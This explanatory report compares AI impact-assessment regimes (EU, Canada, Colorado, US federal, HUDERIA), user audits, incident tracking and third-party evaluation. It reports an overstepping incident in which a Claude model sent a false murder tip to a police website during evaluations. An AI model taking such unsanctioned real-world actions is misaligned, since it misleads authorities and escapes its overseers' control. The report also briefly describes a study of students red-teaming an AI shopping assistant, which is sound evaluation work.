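The EU AI Act requires the risk that remains after mitigation to be "acceptable", but it sets no numerical threshold and leaves the judgement to the developer. For hiring, credit and most other high-risk uses, the developer also certifies its own compliance. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does little to address how a particular city uses a risk score.

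Article 27 deals with that, but it applies to fewer organisations. It requires an FRIA from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public university that ranks job applicants with AI therefore needs an FRIA, while a car maker with the same tool does not, even though a rejected applicant loses just as much in either case.

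The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026. It follows the six-part structure of Article 27 and adds questions to guide the deployer. The table shows how a benefits office might answer for a fraud detector like the Dutch one.

| What the deployer must describe | What a benefits office might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The system scores new childcare claims, and officials investigate the top 2% |
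| How long and how often it will use it | Every working day for two years, on about 400 claims a day |
| Who is likely to be affected | Families who claim, their children, and childcare providers |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups | The system wrongly flags families with a second nationality more often, and they lose their payments |
| Human oversight | A trained official reads the whole file and can reject the score |
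| What it will do if harm occurs | Payments continue during the investigation, and a different official hears any appeal within two weeks |

The fourth part is the hardest because it requires a prediction. An office could grade the harms in this part with Mantelero's right-by-right method of May 2026. The sixth part would probably have helped the Dutch families most, because it requires an office to plan its remedies before anyone needs them.

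The office must finish the assessment before it first uses the system and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. It then sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI products. The Commission plans an automated version of the template that deployers can fill in online.

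ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public meaningfully on the template and to give guidance on making the assessments. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has published a draft explanatory notice on who must make an assessment and when. It also invited only deployers who will have to fill in the template to test it on one of their own systems. People affected by decisions made with these systems can comment on the questions, but they have not been invited to test whether the answers would be useful to them.

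After completing the form, a deployer has to notify the authority but does not need its approval, so it can start using the system without waiting for a reply. The authority can later restrict or withdraw a system that proves dangerous. Deployers that are public authorities also have to enter a summary of the assessment in an EU database, but banks do not.

The penalty for skipping an FRIA is also uncertain. Developers who breach their duties, and deployers who, for example, ignore the instructions for use, risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act's list of breaches with that maximum omits Article 27, which requires the FRIA, so each member state has to decide the penalty. Member states can also decide how far to fine public bodies, if at all.

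### The case for and against the EU's delay

Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In mid-2026, the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The best argument for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. If a developer follows a European standard written for the Act, the law presumes that its system complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, and the others are still in development. Some countries had also not set up the authorities that enforce the rules. Without standards, a small developer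 would have had to work out for itself what "acceptable" risk means, and might have paid for expensive changes that a later standard made unnecessary.

The delay mainly harms the people whom these systems judge. Until the new date, no system legally counts as high-risk, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU, so related rights have no practical effect. These include the right under Article 86 to ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The Act also exempts most systems that are on the market before the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later date therefore lets more systems qualify, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

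Some critics object for the opposite reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only delayed the problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

The missing standards are a much better reason to delay Article 9 than Article 27. A developer may need a standard to know how accurate a diagnostic tool should be, but a benefits office can write down which families it will investigate and how they can appeal without one. The office does need documentation from the developer, and the template was not ready, but the EU could have required public bodies to make a simpler assessment in the meantime.

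### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Since 2020, Canada has required its federal departments to assess AI systems before using them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, even if an official makes the final decision. It does not cover private companies or provincial governments.

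The form is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains how it scores the answers. Each answer about risk adds points, and the total is the *raw impact score*. Suppose a department plans a system that recommends whether to grant disability benefits, and the department's answers give these results.

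| Area | Points in the example | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 30 | 52 |
| Data | 25 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **90** | **169** |

The benefits system scores 90 out of a possible 169, or 53%, which puts it at Level III (high impact). Level I (little or no impact) covers scores up to 25%, Level II (moderate) covers 26% to 50%, Level III covers 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers anything above that.

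The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy, and fair procedures such as audit trails and appeals, and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points (62 or more) can deduct 15% from its raw score, while one that earns fewer gets no deduction. With the deduction, the benefits system would score 90 − 13.5 = 76.5, or 45%, and drop to Level II.

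The level determines which safeguards the department must add. The table lists the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
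| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof that staff completed them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, so some details may have changed. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as strengthening transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

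In the example, a deduction of 13.5 points would let the system refuse someone's benefits without a human making the final decision. Rewarding departments for good safeguards is sensible because it gives them a reason to consult people and protect data early. But an audit trail is a poor substitute for an official who reads the file. It would be safer to let mitigation lower the score without removing the requirement for a human decision.

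The deduction also lowers the level only of projects that score slightly above a boundary. A project with a raw score of 55% drops to Level II, but one with 65% stays at Level III even if its safeguards are perfect.

Adding up the points causes the same problem as averaging harms to different rights. A project could get the maximum scores for decision and impact, totaling 60 points, and still be at Level II if it scored nothing elsewhere. This case is extreme, but questions about data can add more points than questions about the effects on people.

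The instructions also tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If the benefits team did not know the answers to risk questions worth six points, its raw score would be 84, or just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any mitigation. The rule gives teams a reason not to find out the answers, though Canada partly corrects for this incentive by requiring a second assessment before the system goes into use, when staff should know more.

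Canada is more open, because a department must publish its final results on the government's Open Government Portal. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning system for managing work on employment insurance claims. The system had a raw score of 30 under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or give notice. Anyone can read and dispute those answers, which is impossible when an assessment stays in a regulator's files.

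The government's own reviews suggest that publishing assessments has not been enough. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies) lists peer review, explanations to clients and the timing of an assessment's release among the challenges. People the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted for the review asked for better assessments that are easier to find, a public register of automated systems, and stronger oversight. They also wanted the government to examine whether the existing requirements work. These opinions don't measure how accurate completed assessments are, but they come from people who had reason to look for the assessments.

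The officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), and have changed its questions and scoring several times. This makes old scores hard to compare with new ones.

A department that ignores the directive faces no fine like those in the EU Act. The 2023 text allowed whatever measures the Treasury Board considered appropriate under Canada's financial administration law. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a revision that left that section out. It also proposed that departments record complaints and the occasions when staff overrule a system, which would give later assessments some evidence.

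### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required deployers to have a risk management policy and complete regular impact assessments. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the replacement to 14 May 2026. The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027.

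The new law dropped the impact assessment in favour of duties to inform people, according to the AI governance vendor Aona AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the main duties:

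- The developer tells deployers what the system is for, its known limits, the categories of data it learned from and how to use it properly.
- The deployer notifies people before using the system to make such a decision about them.
- If the result is bad for someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it in plain language.
- That person can correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review".

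Suppose a landlord uses a screening tool that confuses an applicant with someone who was evicted. Under the 2024 law, the landlord might have foreseen such mix-ups in an assessment that the applicant would never read. Under the new law, the applicant learns that a tool was involved and why they were refused, and can correct the record. The new law is more useful to an applicant who notices a mistake, but it does much less about unfairness that shows up only when thousands of applicants are compared, because each applicant sees a single decision.

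Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the applicant cannot sue under it. Until 2030, unless a violation was knowing or repeated, businesses also get 60 days to correct it before they face action, and the flat may go to someone else in that time.

How many systems the law covers depends on the meaning of "materially influences", which the attorney general's rules must define. In August 2026 the office proposed two possible tests, one of which would cover many more systems than the other. It published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. EPIC, a US privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted narrower ones, and at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for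 the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding. That is a fair point, but applicants cannot rely on a promise to enforce the law either.

A lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed in April 2026 against Colorado's 2024 law adds to the uncertainty. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended as a result. But in late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the compliance date, the same day that California's rules on automated decisions take effect. A business would be unwise to assume that the lawsuit will free it from having to comply. Some US requirements are local, such as New York City's law requiring audits of certain hiring tools.

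### US federal agencies

Federal agencies have separate rules, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This test is narrower than Canada's, because an agency can argue that a score was only a minor consideration.

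Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects, its costs, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk in writing. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public.

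The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to comply and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these minimum practices. This is an unusually clear rule for when to stop, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them. The agency itself decides whether a system is high-impact, whether it complies and whether to excuse it, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how closely OMB checks those decisions.

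### HUDERIA

In November 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on individual rights, democracy and the rule of law. An assessor first studies the system's context to decide whether it needs a full assessment, then consults the people it may affect. The assessor then rates each possible harm by its scale, the number of people it would reach, its reversibility and its likelihood, and writes a plan to reduce the harms. The assessor repeats these steps as the system or its setting changes.

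For a benefits system, the wider scope could reveal a strain on the courts that an assessment of each family's rights might miss. If thousands of families appeal at once, the courts may be unable to hear them in a reasonable time, and people with unrelated cases would have to wait too.

HUDERIA is a non-binding method that supports the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments that join to have some way of assessing and reducing risks, but they can choose another method. A country could require a HUDERIA assessment before an AI system is used, but it would have to decide for itself when the requirement applies, who receives the assessment and what the penalty is for not complying.

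### Who assesses, who sees it and who can stop the system

| | Who assesses | Who sees the result | Can a bad result stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | The deployer | The market surveillance authority, and the public in summary if the deployer is a public authority | Not automatically, but the authority can restrict or withdraw a dangerous system |
| Canada | The federal department | Anyone | No score forbids use, but senior officials or ministers can refuse approval at Levels III and IV |
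| US federal agencies | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Mainly the agency | Yes, if the system fails the minimum practices and the agency does not waive them |
| Colorado | No assessment required | The affected person gets an explanation of the decision | No, but that person can ask for a human review |
| HUDERIA | Whoever national law names | Depends on national law | Only if national law provides for it |

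In the EU, Canada and the US federal government, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it. The organisation knows its own work and can still change its plans, but it has a conflict of interest. Recipients can reduce the effect of that conflict only by reading the assessment critically. Canada's approach is the strongest here, since journalists and claimants' groups can also read the assessment and may notice an implausible answer that a busy regulator would miss.

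None of these governments automatically forbids a system when an assessment finds a set level of harm to people's rights, but they could require the organisation to set its own limit in advance, as Article 9 already does for a developer's tests. A benefits office would then have to state, before seeing any results, how many families it was prepared to accuse wrongly, and the authority could hold it to that figure.

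## What can users do, and what becomes of their reports?

People affected by an AI system rarely take part in assessing it, but they can read a summary before they use a product, test it while they use it, and report it if it does harm.

### Reading a card before use

Impact assessments are often long and technical, which puts off many of the people they concern. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short card that covers the same topics. The top of the card gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU AI Act. Below that, the card lists the system's benefits, its risks and the measures against each, the data it collects and the accuracy of its models. The card ends with contact details for reporting a problem, the company's registered address and its certificates. A QR code links to the full report.

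The researchers first collected 14 ways of presenting such information, such as icons and traffic-light colours. They then held three focus groups with 12 people: five developers, three compliance experts and four people in neither role. Each person sketched a card for an imaginary system that finds crime hotspots in CCTV footage. The groups' ideas led to eight requirements, including simple language and a way to report problems. The participants came from a company mailing list and its members' contacts, and their median age was 27.5, so they were not a good sample of the public. The wording of an early version suited readers aged 16 or 17, so it was still too hard for some users.

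Next, 235 people in the US each read a card about one imaginary supermarket system and a full report about another, then wrote an email about each. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. In their emails, developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee whether to adopt the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using it, asking for its removal or expressing thanks. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had read.

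| Group | Average score with report | Average score with card | Average time with report | Average time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers (65) | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts (65) | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public (105) | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Members of the public using the card scored higher on average than compliance experts using the full report, although the two groups' tasks differed slightly. But emails scored higher if they discussed risks and mitigations, which the card lists side by side. The study therefore shows that a card helps people make an argument, but doesn't show that it helps them reach the right conclusion about a system.

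The researchers also wrote both documents themselves, whereas a company would write its own card and could leave out anything awkward. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study of model cards, which are similar documents that developers publish on Hugging Face. The study found that developers often filled in the training details but neglected evaluations and environmental effects.

A card is most useful to people who can refuse to use the system it describes. A shopper who dislikes facial recognition can pay at an ordinary till, if the shop still has one. The researchers also made a card for a system that helps allocate housing benefit, but applicants cannot apply to another government instead. For them, the contact details may be the most valuable part of the card.

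If a product has no card, people can turn the card's headings into questions:

- A parent can ask a school what its mathematics tutor stores about a child, who can read it and how to have it deleted.
- A patient can ask whether anyone has tested a diagnostic tool on people of the same age and with the same condition, and whether the doctor can overrule it.
- A worker can ask which decisions about shifts or pay depend on a system, and who hears objections.

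A responsible deployer should know these answers already, so a vague reply is itself a warning.

### Testing a system while using it

Auditing an AI system means giving it many inputs and comparing the outputs. Experts still do most of this work, but companies have begun to involve users. In 2021, for example, Twitter invited the public to look for harmful biases in the software that cropped its images.

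*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform where ordinary people audit image generators. A user tries different prompts, compares the pictures side by side, considers whom a pattern might hurt and writes a structured report. Other users can then discuss the report and try to verify it. In an early trial, one person began with "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and later "in Africa" to see how the pictures changed.

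Users can test a suspicion by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a parent thinks that the mathematics tutor gives girls easier hints. One conversation can't prove this, but the parent could ask ten questions twice each, once under a girl's name and once under a boy's, and have someone who cannot see the names judge which hint is easier. If the tutor ignored names, there would be only about a 1% chance of the girl's hint being easier in at least nine of the ten pairs.

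Because users know the lives a system depicts, they can notice things that experts overlook. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which disabled people reviewed AI-generated images and found that the images mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users who were sad, lonely and inactive. In *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), people who audited search results asked who benefits from a ranking, whom it excludes and whom it harms. Tests of the output alone rarely address these questions.

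Users don't always apply this knowledge unprompted. Most participants in the early WeAudit trial drew on their own experience only after the researchers told them to. Companies often recruit testers through general crowdwork platforms. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work on auditing tools with educators in Hawai'i, warns that this may not give the most productive results.

Users can also share a system's biases. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model make everyday choices while playing characters who differed in race, gender or politics. They deliberately searched for differences between groups and found 506 cases, including in activities as ordinary as ordering lunch. Then 500 people compared pairs of these cases and chose which should be reviewed first.

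People ranked a job interview highest and bedtime reading lowest. They gave priority to choices that were common or had high stakes, and to cases where every character in a group chose the same thing, while the size of the difference mattered less. Some objections would have been hard to predict from the statistics. For example, one person noticed that a scenario about a fishing tournament made Native American characters look less sociable than Hispanic ones.

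But people often treated the results as facts about real groups, although the instructions stated that the characters were simulations. Female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One person objected that this made women look too fearful, and another found it realistic. A vote among users is therefore a poor way to decide which stereotypes are harmless.

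AI tools can help users find more faults, but may make users less careful. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to attack an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI tools and 12 minutes with them. The tools suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. The average success rate rose from 4.0% without the tools to 14.2% with them, although 35 students had no success either way.

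The students submitted 150 of 160 reports from the assisted sessions exactly as the AI drafted them. The tools flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same type of failure as the tools in 264 of those. Yet the study counted only 51 successful attacks, so many of the flags were probably false alarms or trivial. One student admitted that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Companies that collect such reports could receive many polished accounts of problems that nobody has carefully checked.

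Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shops. Before acting on a finding, the practitioners wanted to know what else the testers had tried and whether the attack would still work after a fix. A user who wants a company to act should therefore save the exact prompts and replies, note the date and product version, and record the attempts that didn't produce the problem.

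If an assistant personalises its replies using what it remembers about someone, a tester with a new account may never see the harmful ones. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, including those by users, can miss such harms. Users cannot change the model themselves, so even a well-documented audit only gives the company a reason to act.

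### From a complaint to a database entry

Unlike an incident report, a complaint after a harm goes to someone who may be able to change the outcome. The taxi driver with the invented conviction should start with the licensing authority, which can restore the licence, and ask the police to correct their records. In the EU, people can also complain to the market surveillance authority if they think someone has broken the AI Act. Compensation is separate and depends on liability law.

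An incident report helps other people learn from the case. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and experts, and mostly collects news reports about particular events. This is an obstacle for the driver, whose story may never reach a newspaper.

If the report is accepted, the database's maintainers have to decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that helps them link a report to an earlier incident by finding those with a similar meaning. The database also classes an event as a "variant" if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. A second driver's invented conviction might be recorded as a variant of the first, so the number of incidents can be much smaller than the number of people harmed.

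Researchers who combine databases face the same problem. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a harmful event or continuous episode, together with any later lawsuits, fines or recalls, as one incident. When in doubt, they kept records separate, because wrongly merging two records would erase an incident, whereas missing a match would leave a duplicate. This is sensible for a study of what happened, but it can make the total slightly too high.

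The MIT AI Incident Tracker then rates the incidents in the database. It began with ten kinds of harm, based on CSET's work: physical, infrastructure, property, financial and environmental harm; malicious content; differential treatment; and harm to civil rights, democracy and privacy. Its makers later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

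A language model reads the reports of each incident and rates all 13 kinds of harm on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". The company Arcola AI built and runs this process. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed an earlier export of the data, which covered 1,498 incidents and gave up to three ratings for each kind of harm: direct, indirect and inferred. In the taxi case, the lost income would be a direct financial harm, and if the driver's family then could not pay the rent, that might be an indirect one.

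The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the tracker misses harms that build up over many events and relies on voluntary reports, which vary in detail and make the sample biased. The "negligible" rating also includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. If a news story leaves out a driver's distress, the tracker will rate psychological harm as negligible, just as it would if the driver had felt none.

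According to the initiative, the language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is only limited reassurance, because experts in other studies have agreed poorly about severity. A single model may also repeat a mistake across hundreds of incidents, whereas different people's errors partly cancel out. The initiative advises readers to treat trends as indicative and check them with further analysis.

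### Why a rising count can mislead

Even perfect ratings would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. The invented figures below show how far these three factors can diverge.

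| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of a system | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harm per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| People harmed | 100 | 200 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Incidents on record | 5 | 20 |

Recorded incidents quadrupled, but the number of people harmed only doubled and the risk per use halved. Real usage figures are often missing. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* points out that nobody keeps a register of generative AI use, so a rise in reported deepfakes could mean more deepfakes, better detection or more press attention.

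Mengesha and colleagues propose asking a narrower question that names the people or things at risk, what exposes them, the harm to count and the period. For the police, the question might be: among background checks that use an AI assistant, how many contain an invented conviction each year? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and puts the trend in one of four classes:

- *Escalating:* exposure is rising or steady, and each use is becoming more harmful.
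- *Mitigating:* exposure is rising, but each use is no more harmful than before.
- *Concentrating:* exposure is falling, but each use is at least as harmful as before.
- *Receding:* exposure is falling or steady, and each use is becoming less harmful.

If the evidence is too weak, the analyst leaves the trend unclassified. This method is much better than comparing raw totals, but its labels can sound too reassuring. For example, the invented system above would be labeled "mitigating" even though it harmed twice as many people.

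The researchers tried the method on chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each describing one person, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts. The broader accounts raised the estimated number of harmful conversations to between 10,014 and 110,025. The same number of entries could therefore represent very different numbers of conversations.

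Laws that require incident reports fill few of these gaps. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. The reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and neither requires the reports to be published. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

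### When no user is there to notice

Some incidents happen before a model has any outside users. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

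The tip had been marked as spam, which probably limited the damage but also gave its recipients little reason to investigate. The police had the message, presumably without knowing that a model had written it. Anthropic could have known what its model had done but took weeks to find out. A public database could not have helped, because it depends on someone recognising and describing an incident.

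MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the law should cover testing and development as well as released products. They cite a news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong. Many of these may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell which unless the companies share their records.

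NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The workshop report, IR 8621, examines gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to AI incidents. Its areas for future work include dividing roles, monitoring systems, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and explore ways to help model developers prepare.

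The report reflects participants' views and does not measure how often responses fail. It also covers more than NIST plans to address immediately. The workshop slides, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, describe one planned workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. A false murder tip fits that description fairly well, but guidance for cases like a taxi driver losing three months' income may take longer.

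### The case for verified harm tracking

In November 2026, as Washington debated whether to slow AI development, Burcu Esmer of the Wharton School and N. Bugra Ozel of the University of Texas called for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*. The idea is attractive because both sides of that debate need to know which harms are growing. Common definitions would make records comparable, and independent checks would make them less dependent on news stories and companies' own accounts.

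However, verification would be slow and sometimes impossible. To confirm the taxi driver's case, an investigator would need the assistant's log, the police file and the licensing authority's correspondence. Three organisations hold these records, and each might refuse to share them for legal or commercial reasons. A tracker that counted only proven cases would leave out many people who never had access to the evidence. It would be fairer to publish reported and verified cases separately and say why each unverified case has not been verified.

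Verified cases would still have to be compared with figures for how much people use each system, and perhaps only the companies have those figures. People would also still disagree about how severe the cases are.

A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a league table of verified harms could make the more careful company look worse and discourage monitoring. To reduce this effect, a tracker could also publish how much of each company's activity was checked and how long the company took to find each incident.

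## Can outsiders check a company's own assessment?

Most assessments of AI systems come from the organisation that wants to sell or use the system. That organisation benefits from a mild result and usually keeps the assessment private, although Canadian federal departments have to publish theirs. When a company brings in outsiders, it normally chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. This is slightly overstated, since academics also test released products, but they rarely see what happened before the release.

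Companies have reasonable grounds for assessing their own systems. A bank's staff know which records they left out of a credit model and why, and they can change the model next week. An outsider might need a month to discover the omission and has no power to correct it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but cannot replace it. Its members would obviously prefer to keep control, but the argument that insiders know more is sound. However, the same staff also know when the launch is due and what a delay would cost, which could bias their assessment.

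### Three kinds of check

| | Internal audit | Hired outside auditor | Research without the company's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Staff from outside the team that built the system | A firm or research group under contract | Academics, journalists or campaigners |
| What they can see | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract allows | The public product and public documents |
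| Who pays | The company | Usually the company | Universities, charities or newspapers |
| Who can bury the result | The company | The company, unless a law or the contract requires publication | Hardly anyone, though the company can block the researchers' accounts |

Suppose an internal auditor, a hired outside auditor and an academic all examine the same hiring tool. The internal auditor can read the log of every rejected applicant, and the hired auditor can too if the contract covers it. The academic can only send in matched résumés and compare the replies, but is free to publish the results.

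Payment is a problem even for honest auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. If a group of ten people gets 60% of its income from one developer, a harsh report could lose it the money that pays six of them. Groups with other sources of money are in a better position. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety research group Redwood commented that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists wants would address this problem by providing independent funding and accreditation. A shared fund could make assessors less likely to lose a client over a critical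 report, provided that the companies do not control the fund.

A company can ignore researchers who evaluate its systems without its consent. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a proposal called coordinated flaw disclosure, modelled on how security researchers report software vulnerabilities. It includes a process for settling disputes about whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. AI needs this process more than ordinary software does, because a company can easily reply that the user asked for the offensive answer.

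Some developers now voluntarily give outside evaluators access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. An evaluator who works on site but has no say over which tests to run may learn very little.

### A prototype for outside assurance

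Hired auditors also lack an agreed method. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a prototype method that an outside professional could apply to many kinds of system. They borrow the word "assurance" from accounting, where an audit checks whether a firm's records are accurate and assurance also examines how the firm produced them. They want assurance to take place throughout a project and end in advice, whereas people tend to associate audits with punishment after the event.

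The procedure has four steps:

1. The assessor identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the first decision to use AI through to monitoring, and collects the data, code, models and documents.
3. For each topic within a stage, the assessor gives one grade for the process and another for the outcome. The grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.
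4. The assessor grades the whole system and writes a report, with recommendations based on what the next grade up would require.

One topic is whether the system suits the organisation's existing work. The process is rated Lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is rated Lagging if the old way was better in every relevant respect.

Grading process and outcome separately is a good idea for harms and mitigations too. A benefits office could consult families carefully about a fraud detector, choose sensible safeguards, and still wrongly flag more immigrants than other claimants. It would deserve a high grade for process and a low one for outcome. An office that never looked for harms might have a low error rate by luck, and the rate could rise when the claimants change.

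The grade for the whole system is one of four:

- The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
- It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
- It follows best practice.

The first of these is probably the most useful, because if a company withholds its data, the report records that. Counting every topic equally is a weaker feature, because a failure to watch for harm after launch could count no more than a poor fit with office routine.

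Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems and interviewed 11 people for one to two hours each. Four had worked on a tool that tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other seven were involved with a system for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it.

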